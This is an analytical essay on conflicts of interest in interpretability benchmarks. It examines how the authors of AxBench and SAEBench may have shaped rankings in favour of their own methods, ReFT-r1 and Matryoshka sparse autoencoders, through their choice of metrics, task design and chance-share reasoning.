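# When the authors of an interpretability benchmark also propose the winning method

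## What it means for benchmark authors to have a stake in the result

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside neural networks, for example which of the numbers that a language model computes while reading a text correspond to French or to sarcasm. They have proposed many methods for this and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, data and scoring rules. Whoever builds a benchmark chooses the tasks, the metrics and the baselines, which are the existing or simple methods that newer methods have to beat. Sometimes the builders also enter a method of their own, meaning one that at least one of them helped to propose. If that method comes first, it may be the best one available, but the builders' choices may also have favored it.

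### What an interpretability benchmark scores

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for two common interpretability tasks, concept detection and steering. In concept detection, a method uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) to predict whether a given concept is present in the text. In steering, a method changes those activations while the model runs to alter its output, for example to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. For detection, language models wrote texts with and without each concept, so every text came with a label. For steering, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

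Many of the methods under comparison are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The average number of latents active at once is the SAE's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. SAEs are attractive mainly because they are trained without a list of concepts to look for, but this also makes them hard to score.

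Image classifiers can be scored by their error rate because people have already labelled the pictures. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts that a language model uses internally. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason SAE developers rely on proxies, chiefly how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations at a given L0. It also points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by activating a single latent for each input, yet a reader would learn nothing about the model from it. Karvonen and colleagues knew of no single ideal metric, so they scored SAEs on eight.

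When several imperfect metrics are available, the choice among them can determine the ranking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how far the SAEBench metrics agree with one another. He is a co-author of SAEBench, so the criticism runs against his own interest. He used a correlation that equals 1 when two metrics rank the SAEs in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for four SAEs with deliberately large differences, but only 0.08 for four close variants of a single design. With only four SAEs in each group, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop matters because developers usually compare close variants, and for those the choice of metric nearly determines the winner.

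Statisticians have had this problem for decades in cluster analysis, where an algorithm sorts objects into groups that nobody knows in advance. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018) notes that an error rate is a natural measure when the classes are known, but that without known classes, the best solution for the same data can depend on the quality criterion. Authors still influence the result when the labels are known. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of tasks alone could considerably change how algorithms compare in mainstream areas of machine learning such as computer vision and language processing. Interpretability therefore differs from image classification in degree. Authors in both fields choose the tasks, but interpretability researchers often also have to choose what counts as a right answer.

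### Conflict of interest, bias and misconduct

A benchmark author with a method of their own has a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines this as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a benchmark, the primary interest is a sound comparison. Secondary interests include money, recognition, career advancement and favours to colleagues, and the last three probably matter most in academic work. The conflict comes from a person's position and exists whether or not it affects their judgement, so, as the *Principles* explains, identifying one is not an accusation. An outsider can often do so from the author lists alone.

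Bias is a property of the result. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials, define it as a systematic error in results or inferences and distinguish it from imprecision. The distinction also applies to benchmarks. Averaging many runs of a benchmark that is merely noisy brings the score closer to the right answer, but reruns of a biased benchmark may agree with one another and all be wrong in the same direction. A bias can be trivial or account for an entire finding, and it can inflate or deflate a method's score. It is usually impossible to know how much bias has affected a particular study. A study with a flawed design may still reach the correct result, so Higgins and his co-editors prefer to speak of a *risk* of bias.

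Misconduct requires an intention: somebody knows that the comparison is unfair and presents it as fair. Bias needs nothing of the sort. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, describe several ways in which well-meaning researchers end up favouring their own work:

- A bug lowers a rival method's score and the researchers accept the low score, though they would have hunted for the error if their own method had done that badly.
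- They run a rival with poor settings, or in a variant that specialists know to be weak, because they have less experience with it.
- They improve their own method by trial and error on the same data sets that later appear in the comparison, so that it fits those data unusually well.
- They leave out a strong competitor, perhaps without being aware of why.
- They choose the main metric, the graphs and the wording in a way that flatters the new method.

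These points concern papers that introduce a method and compare it with older ones. A benchmark author can also go wrong simply by holding a sincere belief about what matters. Suppose a researcher believes that one failing of SAEs matters more than all the others. She may well design both a metric that detects it and an SAE that avoids it. Her SAE will then score well on her metric, and the score may be accurate. Any error would lie in concluding that her SAE is better because it avoids this failing. That conclusion depends on whether she was right about what matters, which rerunning her code would not settle.

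The National Academies reject the argument, in medicine, that people should judge the results and ignore the interests behind them. Their main reason is that most people who depend on a professional decision can't assess whether it was sound, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. The argument is stronger for benchmarks, because a rival group can rerun the whole comparison when the code and data are public, which nobody can do with a doctor's prescription. But the published files rarely include the tasks and metrics that the authors tried and dropped, so readers can't see a good part of the judgement behind the benchmark.

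### Degrees of overlap and kinds of winning

Conflicts of this kind come in two degrees. In same-paper overlap, one paper introduces both the benchmark and a method evaluated on it. AxBench, for example, also proposes a steering method called ReFT-r1. In shared-author overlap, the benchmark and the method appear in different papers with at least one author in common. SAEBench, for example, covers seven SAE designs, including P-annealing, which comes from an earlier paper whose first author, Karvonen, is also an author of SAEBench.

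Same-paper overlap looks more serious than shared-author overlap. The authors can adjust both the method and the benchmark while they watch the scores. They also have a paper to publish, which is harder if their new method loses to the old ones. With shared-author overlap, the method is often already fixed by the time the benchmark appears, and the person with the stake may be one author among fifteen, as in SAEBench. But this kind of overlap is much easier to miss. Anyone who reads the AxBench abstract learns that ReFT-r1 is the authors' own, whereas a reader of SAEBench has to compare author lists. If the method comes after the benchmark, an author who already knows the benchmark well can also design the method to score well on it.

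Authors use "winning" for at least three different outcomes. A method can come first overall. It can come first within a class, for instance as the best method that works on activations even though plain prompting does better, which is roughly ReFT-r1's result on steering. Or it can lead on only some metrics, as Matryoshka SAEs do on five of eight in SAEBench. Van Mechelen and colleagues make a related distinction between unconditional answers ("A beats B") and conditional ones ("A beats B on these data and by this criterion"). They are wary of picking an overall winner by averaging across criteria, because the criteria often have no common scale, and they complain that researchers average anyway for convenience.

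Each extra way to win makes a win more likely. If ten equally good methods are compared on eight independent metrics, each method has a 10% chance of leading on any particular metric, but about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of leading on at least one. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers the second figure. It will still be well above 10%, so "best on some metrics" is a much weaker claim than "best".

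### What would count as neutral

A neutral comparison is a study whose purpose is the comparison itself, by authors with no stake in any of the methods. Boulesteix and colleagues give three criteria for it:

- **A.** The article exists mainly to compare methods, not to present a new one.
- **B.** Whoever runs the comparison is "reasonably neutral".
- **C.** There are rational grounds for the choice of metrics, competing methods and data.

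Boulesteix and her co-authors chose the word "reasonably" in criterion B deliberately. Their example contrasts an author who published a new method six months earlier with one who has often used several of the competing methods in consulting work and has studied three of them more closely. The second author has preferences too, but they are weaker and spread over several methods. Neutrality on this view comes in degrees, and a benchmark loses less of it by sharing an author with a single old method than by appearing in the same paper as a new one. Criterion C is the hard one for interpretability because no measure for SAEs is as natural a choice as the error rate was for the classification methods Boulesteix and her co-authors had in mind.

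They conclude that the inventors of a method should offer a convincing illustration of its promise and leave the real comparison to other teams. In support, they report that none of the 43 new-method papers they surveyed found the new method to be worse than existing ones. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), a later experiment on the same problem, also traces part of the over-optimism to authors naturally wanting to show their method in a positive light.

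Still, a neutral team may lack expertise. Van Mechelen and colleagues want a neutral study's team to be, as a group, about equally familiar with every method in it. In a small, young field, the people who know the methods well enough to run them properly are largely the people who invented them. A team of outsiders would have no favourite, but it might run every method badly.

A benchmark that includes its authors' own method can still be fairly neutral about the other methods. If researchers who proposed method A report that B beats C, their stake in A gives them no obvious reason to favor B or C. Boulesteix and colleagues considered extracting neutral comparisons from method papers in this way. They advise caution, since researchers who have put most of their energy into A have probably given B and C less attention than either would get in a dedicated study.

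### The chance share

To judge whether benchmark authors' own methods win suspiciously often, we need to know how often they would win anyway. The simplest estimate is the chance share, k/n, where n is the number of methods compared and k is the number that are the authors' own. This is how often one of their methods would come first if every method were equally likely to win.

If a benchmark compares ten methods and one is the authors' own, the chance share is 10%. A win for that method probably reflects something other than luck, although the chance share can't distinguish quality from favouritism. If a benchmark compares seven methods and five have a benchmark author among their inventors, the chance share is 71%, so a win for one of the five is to be expected. A cause, good or bad, that guaranteed a win for one of the authors' methods would make that win ten times as likely as under pure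 chance in the first benchmark, but only 1.4 times as likely in the second. Observing the win therefore gives much less support to any such cause in the second benchmark.

Adding the chance shares across benchmarks also gives the number of own-method wins to expect from luck alone. With shares of 1/10, 1/5 and 5/7, that is about one win across the three benchmarks. If the benchmarks are independent, own methods would win all three by luck only 1.4% of the time.

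The count depends on what qualifies as a separate competitor. SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs but only seven designs. Counting designs makes more sense, because a small and a large version of one design are not separate competitors. If each variant counts, authors who enter several variants of their own method raise both k and the number of wins expected by chance.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that all the methods are equally good, which there is little reason to expect. Researchers publish a method because they believe it improves on what exists, they have usually seen it do so in their own trials, and they can borrow whatever worked in older methods. Some baselines may be included only as reference points, with no real chance of winning. If a new method had a 40% chance of being the best of ten, a perfectly fair benchmark without any noise would rank it first 40% of the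 time, against a chance share of 10%. None of that 30-point difference would be due to bias. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the benchmark includes a baseline as strong as prompting is for steering, even a favoured method may win less often than k/n. A win rate above the chance share therefore doesn't explain why authors' own methods win more often. To find out, one has to look at how the same methods perform when people without a stake in them run the comparison.

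## AxBench and the steering method its authors introduced

AxBench introduces ReFT-r1 and also tests LoReFT, which comes from a 2024 paper with the same first author, Zhengxuan Wu. All seven of that paper's authors are among AxBench's eight. Prompting beat both methods on steering, and ReFT-r1 came third on detection. But ReFT-r1 steered far better than any other method that adds a single direction to the activations, and AxBench's design might have favoured that result.

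### How AxBench builds and scores its tasks

AxBench starts from a list of concepts described in plain English. The descriptions are short labels that an automatic pipeline produced for the latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each site has a detection task and a steering task, for a total of eight tasks.

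Each concept has a training set of 144 pairs of instructions and responses, half with the concept and half without. To make the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini (a small commercial model from OpenAI) first classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics. It then answers instructions of that kind and works the concept into each answer. For the negative examples, the Gemma model answers instructions as it normally would. All concepts share the same negatives, which keeps the cost of training data below one cent per concept.

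The test set for detection has the same structure, plus a harder kind of negative. For these, GPT-4o-mini picks a word that is related to the concept but has a second meaning, and writes a text that uses the second meaning. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. GPT-4o-mini also writes the positive examples, while Gemma writes the ordinary negatives, so a detector could separate those two groups by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style instead of the concept. Style can't separate the positives from the hard negatives in this way, because GPT-4o-mini writes both.

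A detection method scores each token (a word or piece of a word), and the highest score in a text becomes the score of the whole text. The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions. GPT-4o-mini judges Gemma's steered answers and gives each one 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For an answer with a concept score of 1, an instruction score of 2 and a fluency score of 2, this is

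3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5,

compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept therefore earns nothing, and neither does an answer that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when its three individual scores are all 1. A method that averages 0.165 therefore scored zero on at least 83.5% of its answers.

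Steering methods also need a strength setting, called the steering factor. If the factor is too small, the output hardly changes, and if it is too large, the output turns to gibberish. Wu and colleagues tried several factors for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. Without this split, a method could score higher because its factor happened to suit the answers in the test.

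### How ReFT-r1 works

ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation finetuning. "Rank-1" means that for each concept it learns only one direction, a vector *w* with as many entries as the model's activation vector. Training goes as follows:

1. **Detect.** For each token *i* with activation *hᵢ*, compute the score *aᵢ* = ReLU(*hᵢ* · *w*). The dot product measures how far the activation points along *w*, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
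2. **Intervene.** Take the *k* highest scores in the text and average them to get a number *m*. Add *m* times *w* to the activation of every token.
3. **Compute the loss.** Let the model predict the response with this change in place, and calculate

   loss = −Σₜ log P(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) + λ Σ |*aᵢ*|,

   where *x* is the instruction, *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the response, and the second sum runs over the tokens outside the top *k*. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

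Suppose a text has four tokens with scores of 0, 0.2, 3 and 5, and *k* is 2. The top two scores average 4, so training adds 4*w* to all four activations. The second term of the loss is 0.2λ.

The first term gets smaller when the altered model gives the training response a higher probability. For a response full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge, this pushes *w* towards a direction that makes the model write about the bridge. The second term pushes the detection scores towards zero on all but a few tokens, as a good detector of a specific concept would do. The size of the intervention in step 2 depends on the detection scores, so during training *w* can't steer strongly unless it also produces high scores somewhere in the text.

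After training, Wu and colleagues use *w* like any other direction. They take its dot product with the activations to detect the concept and add a multiple of it to the activations to steer the model.

The other single-direction methods differ mainly in how they find their vector:

- **Difference-in-means (DiffMean)** subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. There is no training.
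- **The linear probe (Probe)** trains a direction to classify tokens as coming from positive or negative examples.
- **The supervised steering vector (SSV)** trains a vector that makes the positive responses more likely when added to the activations.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the direction along which the activations of the positive examples vary most. **Linear artificial tomography (LAT)** does the same with differences between pairs of activations.
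- **SAEs** come already trained, and the latent whose label supplied the concept also supplies the direction.

The probe is trained for detection and SSV for steering. Wu and colleagues describe ReFT-r1 as combining these two objectives, and it is the only method in the comparison trained for both detection and steering, the two abilities AxBench scores.

This close fit between method and benchmark may simply reflect a sincere belief that a useful interpretability tool should both find a concept and control it. Readers who share that belief have good reason to value a method that does both, but anyone who only wants to control a model's output doesn't need detection, and prompting does that better on AxBench.

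### What the results were

These are the average steering scores over the four sites:

| Method | What it changes | Steering score (0–2) | Authors' own method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the prompt | 0.894 | no |
| LoReFT | activations, along a few learned directions | 0.741 | yes, from the 2024 paper |
| SFT (full finetuning) | all of the model's weights | 0.676 | no |
| LoRA | weights, through small added matrices | 0.615 | no |
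| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one direction | 0.543 | yes, from the same paper |
| DiffMean | activations, along one direction | 0.239 | no |
| SAE | activations, along one direction | 0.165 | no |
| SAE-A | activations, along one direction | 0.157 | no |
| LAT | activations, along one direction | 0.127 | no |
| PCA | activations, along one direction | 0.105 | no |
| Probe | activations, along one direction | 0.098 | no |
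| SSV | activations, along one direction | 0.026 | no |

In the SAE-A variant, the authors used the training examples to pick the latent. The SFT figure covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as DiffMean, the next-best single-direction method, and beat it at all four sites. But its average of 0.543 means that at least 46% of its answers scored zero. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 "competitive on both tasks". For steering, that is fair in comparison with LoRA but generous in comparison with prompting. The per-site scores in their code repository show that the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting depends heavily on the model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. At layer 31 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 and prompting scored 1.072. Prompting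 improved a lot with the larger model and ReFT-r1 did not, which is a bad sign for using ReFT-r1 on even larger models.

On detection, DiffMean averaged 0.942, the probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, with no statistically significant difference between them. Detection probably can't separate good methods very well, because a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and doesn't use Gemma's activations, reached 0.914. That leaves a better method little room to score higher. The three-way tie is therefore weak evidence for or against ReFT-r1, except that its detection training gave it no measurable advantage over DiffMean, which simply subtracts averages.

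In the text of the March 2025 version, Wu and colleagues put ReFT-r1's win rate against SAEs on steering at 88.0%, but the figures in their table average 81.8%. The slip favors their own method but doesn't affect the ranking, since both numbers are far above the 50% that would indicate a tie.

### How often the authors' methods would have won by chance

These are the chance shares for four ways of grouping the methods:

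| Comparison | Methods | Authors' own | Chance share | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steering methods | 12 | 2 | 17% | Prompting |
| Finetuning methods (LoReFT, SFT, LoRA) | 3 | 1 | 33% | LoReFT |
| Single-direction steering methods | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | ReFT-r1 |
| All detection methods | 12 | 1 | 8% | DiffMean, in a near tie |

The authors' methods took neither of the benchmark's overall first places. But prompting was the only steering method to beat LoReFT, and the authors' methods led both of the other classes. If all methods were equally good and the two classes independent, that would happen about 4% of the time (1/3 × 1/8). The methods aren't equally good, though, because DiffMean and the probe never train on the model's output and so should not be expected to steer as well as a method that does.

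Wu and colleagues also drew the boundaries between the classes. They count LoReFT as a finetuning method in their results, but when they survey earlier work they discuss ReFT, the family it belongs to, under representation-based steering. LoReFT does edit the activations and leave the weights unchanged. If it moved into the class of activation methods, that class would have nine members, two of them from Wu and colleagues, so a winner picked at random would be theirs 22% of the time. LoReFT would lead the class and ReFT-r1 would come second, so the winning method would still be theirs.

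Their classification is defensible. An SAE offers one direction per concept, so it makes sense to compare it with other methods that do the same. A single direction is also easier to inspect than an edit along several. But the repository applies the distinction unevenly. Its "Rank-1 steering leaderboard" leaves out LoReFT, LoRA and SFT but keeps prompting, which has no rank. Leaving out those three moves ReFT-r1 from fifth place to second among the methods from the original paper.

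### Design choices that could have favoured ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1 trains on 72 responses labelled as containing the concept, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same recipe as the positive texts in the detection test. The steering test takes its instructions from a separate collection, but the training responses are still examples of what the judge scores highly, since they answer an instruction and work in the concept. SAEs train on unlabelled text and get no such examples. Comparing ReFT-r1 with SAEs therefore partly measures the value of labels, which probably help.

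This can explain some of ReFT-r1's lead over SAEs, but not its lead over DiffMean, the probe, LAT, PCA or SSV, because they all learn from the same generated data. The loss is a more likely explanation for that lead. ReFT-r1 trains directly on what the model writes after the intervention, as do LoReFT, LoRA and SFT, and these four methods rank highest after prompting. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, might also favour methods trained this way because their outputs resemble its own writing, though any such bias didn't help SSV, which trains on the same responses and came last.

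An SAE can lose to ReFT-r1 on AxBench because its latents are badly labelled. Every concept in the benchmark is one for which an SAE supposedly has a latent, which seems to favour SAEs, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are often poor. Suppose a latent labelled "legal contracts" really responds to numbered lists. The SAE then has to detect and steer towards legal contracts with a direction for numbered lists, while ReFT-r1 learns from 72 texts about legal contracts.

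Wu and colleagues built SAE-A to select latents without relying on their labels. It measures how well each latent separates the positive from the negative training examples and uses the one with the highest AUROC. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels probably accounted for most of the SAEs' deficit on detection. Steering did not improve, and SAE-A scored 0.157, against 0.165 for the ordinary SAEs.

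Labels may still matter for steering. SAE-A picks the latent that best *detects* the concept, which need not be the one that best causes the model to write about it. A latent could respond reliably to a concept in the input but have little influence on the output. Giving SAEs the training labels was a real concession, but AxBench used them only to find latents that detect concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench with a different supervised procedure for selecting and labelling latents.

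AxBench trained ReFT-r1 but used pretrained SAEs. Someone who trained new SAEs with the benchmark in mind might have obtained better scores. If I were an SAE developer, I would not make much of this objection. AxBench judged Gemma Scope to be the best set of SAEs available for these models, and training SAEs on that scale is expensive. If a team had trained its own SAEs and reported bad results, readers would also have suspected that it had trained them badly.

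Wu and colleagues rescale the learned directions to length one before using them, so that a given amount of steering means the same thing for each method. This is harmless for most methods, since only the direction matters and the steering factor supplies the strength. But in its original form, SSV adds the vector to the activations unscaled during training, so the vector's length determines the strength of the intervention. Wu and colleagues say that the unit-norm rule makes SSV hard to use. ReFT-r1 doesn't have this difficulty, because during training it gets its strength from the top-*k* detection scores and can intervene strongly even with a vector of length one.

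This is the most worrying of the choices because SSV is the method most similar to ReFT-r1. Both train a single vector to make the same kind of response more likely. ReFT-r1 mainly adds the detection scores and the sparsity penalty, so the gap between the two methods should show how much these additions help. But SSV averaged only 0.026 on steering, which is worse than the probe, even though the probe isn't trained for steering. Since SSV's vectors scored 0.912 on detection, the method probably wasn't tested properly on steering. If so, AxBench shows that ReFT-r1 beats directions found without any steering objective, but not whether it beats a simple steering vector with a sensible length.

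The authors adopted the rule from earlier work on SAEs and disclosed the problem it caused, and nothing suggests they chose it to hurt SSV. This looks more like the innocent pattern Boulesteix and her co-authors described, in which researchers accept a rival's low score too readily.

Wu and colleagues tuned the methods separately, which makes it less likely that a rival ran with poor settings. They chose the settings of the single-direction methods by detection score, using ten concepts that are also among the 500 in the test. This overlap is only 2% of the concepts and can't have moved the averages much. Tuning on detection may matter more, because the settings that make a vector a good detector could be poor ones for steering. That would hurt a method that ties detection and steering together, as ReFT-r1 does, less than a method built for steering alone.

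ReFT-r1 also has more to tune. Its loss contains *k* and λ, while DiffMean's formula has no settings. This is an ordinary advantage of a more flexible method, and anyone who tuned ReFT-r1 would also have it.

### Which findings suited the authors

Wu and colleagues work on methods that read and alter a model's activations, yet they report that a well-written prompt steers better than all of these methods, including their own ReFT-r1. They list this result first in their conference lay summary. To present ReFT-r1 as the winner, they could have left out prompting and finetuning and compared activation methods only with each other, and few readers would have objected. They were also modest about LoReFT, since the abstract ranks "finetuning" second without mentioning that the best finetuning method was their own.

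The size of the SAE deficit needs independent confirmation more than the success of prompting does. The poor performance of SAEs gave the paper its title, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, and it also suits the authors' interests. Along with the benchmark, Wu and colleagues released large dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions, trained on about 16,000 concepts, which they advertise in their repository as "drop-in replacements for standard SAEs". They did not invent DiffMean, but they were offering it as a replacement for SAEs, so their comparison of the two is less disinterested than DiffMean's outside origin suggests. Poor labels and a detection-based choice of latents also worked against the SAEs.

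## SAEBench and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, whereas AxBench compares them with other kinds of methods, including a rival that its authors proposed. Karvonen and colleagues, who wrote SAEBench, had helped invent most of the SAE designs it tests. One of those designs, the Matryoshka SAE, did best on five of the eight metrics. That result ranks it only among SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

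### Feature absorption and the nested dictionary

SAE training favours solutions with few active latents, which can make individual latents harder to interpret. Suppose an SAE has learned one latent for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant". Activating both on "elephant" is redundant, because the word always starts with E. The SAE can instead store the "starts with E" direction in the elephant latent and switch the first latent off for that word. This lowers L0, the number of active latents, and the reconstruction stays just as accurate. But the first latent now activates on words that start with E except "elephant", and its label is unlikely to mention the exception.

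Chanin et al. (2024) named this fault feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption*. Changing the size or sparsity of their SAEs didn't remove it. Larger dictionaries tend to make it worse because they have room for additional narrow latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) described a case in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because that name had its own latent.

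Their remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order, and the first part of the dictionary has to work as an SAE without the rest. In the main experiment, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents, and the smaller dictionaries inside it consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Each of the five dictionaries produces its own reconstruction, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

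loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂ₘ*‖² + α*L*ₐᵤₓ

Here *x* is the original activation vector, *x̂ₘ* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the sum runs over the five dictionary sizes. The last term, weighted by α, is a standard addition from earlier work on SAEs. The formula needs no penalty on active latents, because the SAE keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens and sets the others to zero.

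Suppose the "starts with E" latent is number 100 and the elephant latent is number 40,000, which only the largest dictionary contains. If latent 100 stays off for "elephant", the four smaller dictionaries have nothing to supply the "starts with E" direction, so four of the five error terms go up. Absorption therefore raises the loss here, whereas in an ordinary SAE it lowers L0 without increasing reconstruction error.

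At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the same design without nesting, and took about 50% longer to train. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tries to balance absorption in Matryoshka SAEs against hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small blends related concepts into one latent, but reports that both problems remain.

### What SAEBench measures

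Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of all seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order. The eight metrics are:

- **Loss recovered** measures reconstruction. The authors replace the model's activations with the SAE's version and check how well the model still predicts the next token. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the result is as bad as setting the activations to zero.
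- **Automated interpretability** tests whether people could describe what a latent stands for. A language model writes a description from texts that activate the latent, then uses it to guess which other texts will do so.
- **Sparse probing** looks for single latents that match known concepts. For each of 35 tasks, such as recognising a language or a profession, the authors train a simple classifier on the one latent that differs most between the two classes.
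- **Feature absorption** uses first letters, since the right answers are known. The authors find the main latents for each letter and measure how much of the letter's direction comes from other latents instead.
- **Unlearning** tests whether an SAE can remove knowledge. The authors force biology-related latents to negative values and look for wrong answers about dangerous biology, while requiring the model to keep nearly all its correct answers in unrelated subjects.
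- **RAVEL** tests whether one fact can change without affecting others. A successful intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that saw only male professors and female nurses, so it partly uses gender to tell the professions apart. The authors set the latents most related to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the gender bias reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.
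- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** does something similar with several classes. Setting the latents for "dentist" to zero should hurt a classifier for dentists and leave the one for architects alone.

### Where Matryoshka SAEs did best

The main comparison uses Gemma-2-2B and the largest dictionaries. For L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% on several metrics, notably SCR and absorption. In the Matryoshka paper, the absorption rate at an L0 of 40 was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the same design without nesting. As dictionaries grew, most designs became worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

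Sparse probing is the weakest of the five wins. All designs scored within a narrow range, and ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest. In their online summary of March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues count five wins in the heading but call Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on sparse probing in the text, so four clear wins and a near tie would be a fairer count.

On reconstruction, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven when L0 was below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. The gaps mostly closed at higher L0, but above an L0 of 200 Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead on the other metrics. Earlier researchers had found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200, so this limit matters less than it might seem, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't invent the range to suit the new design.

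The choice of model is harder to assess. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR when tested on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts like professions too poorly for the metric to work, and they cite this as a reason to focus on Gemma. The explanation is plausible, since no SAE can separate two concepts that the model doesn't represent. But they offer it after seeing both sets of results, and it gives less weight to the model on which Matryoshka SAEs did worse. They also warn that the advantage may shrink or vanish with smaller dictionaries. The main result therefore comes from favourable conditions, although these are also the closest to how people use SAEs.

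### Where the metrics came from

Karvonen and colleagues sort their metrics into existing, adapted and novel ones. Their reference list shows which of them had worked on each metric before:

| Metric | Type | SAEBench authors behind the earlier work | Matryoshka best at L0 40–200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | existing | none | no |
| Automated interpretability | existing | none | no |
| Sparse probing | existing | Nanda | yes, narrowly |
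| RAVEL | existing | none | yes |
| Feature absorption | adapted | Chanin, Bloom | yes |
| Unlearning | adapted | Farrell, Lau, Conmy | no |
| SCR | novel | Karvonen, Rager, Marks, Nanda | yes |
| TPP | novel | Karvonen, Rager, Marks, Nanda | yes |

Three of Matryoshka SAEs' five wins are on metrics that the SAEBench authors adapted from their own work or created for the benchmark. If sparse probing also counts, because Neel Nanda co-wrote the 2023 paper behind it, five of the eight metrics come at least partly from SAEBench authors. Matryoshka SAEs won four of those five and one of the other three. Eight metrics are too few to establish a pattern, though the split looks suspicious. If the five wins were distributed at random across the eight metrics, at least four would be on those five metrics 29% of the time.

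The individual metrics are more informative than the count. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption, so their win on that metric mainly shows that they work as intended. Someone who doesn't care about absorption has little reason to be impressed by it.

SCR and TPP are further from the method's training objective, since no term in the Matryoshka loss involves gender, professions or classifiers. The wins therefore suggest that the nesting improves more than first-letter latents. They aren't fully independent, though, because both metrics involve using a classifier to pick latents and then setting those latents to zero. The differences between designs on SCR were similar for any number of removed latents from 5 to 50.

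TPP also gave higher scores to SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, than to SAEs trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random model, and that TPP is meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. They may be right, but a new metric that behaves this way deserves less trust than an established one.

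RAVEL provides the best evidence of real progress. Its designers included AxBench's first author but nobody from SAEBench, and they were not trying to measure absorption. Karvonen and colleagues did change how the test selects latents and used only cities and Nobel laureates, but they took the new selection procedure from another outside paper. If Matryoshka SAEs had won only on absorption, SCR and TPP, their success would be much easier to attribute to the authors' preferences in metrics.

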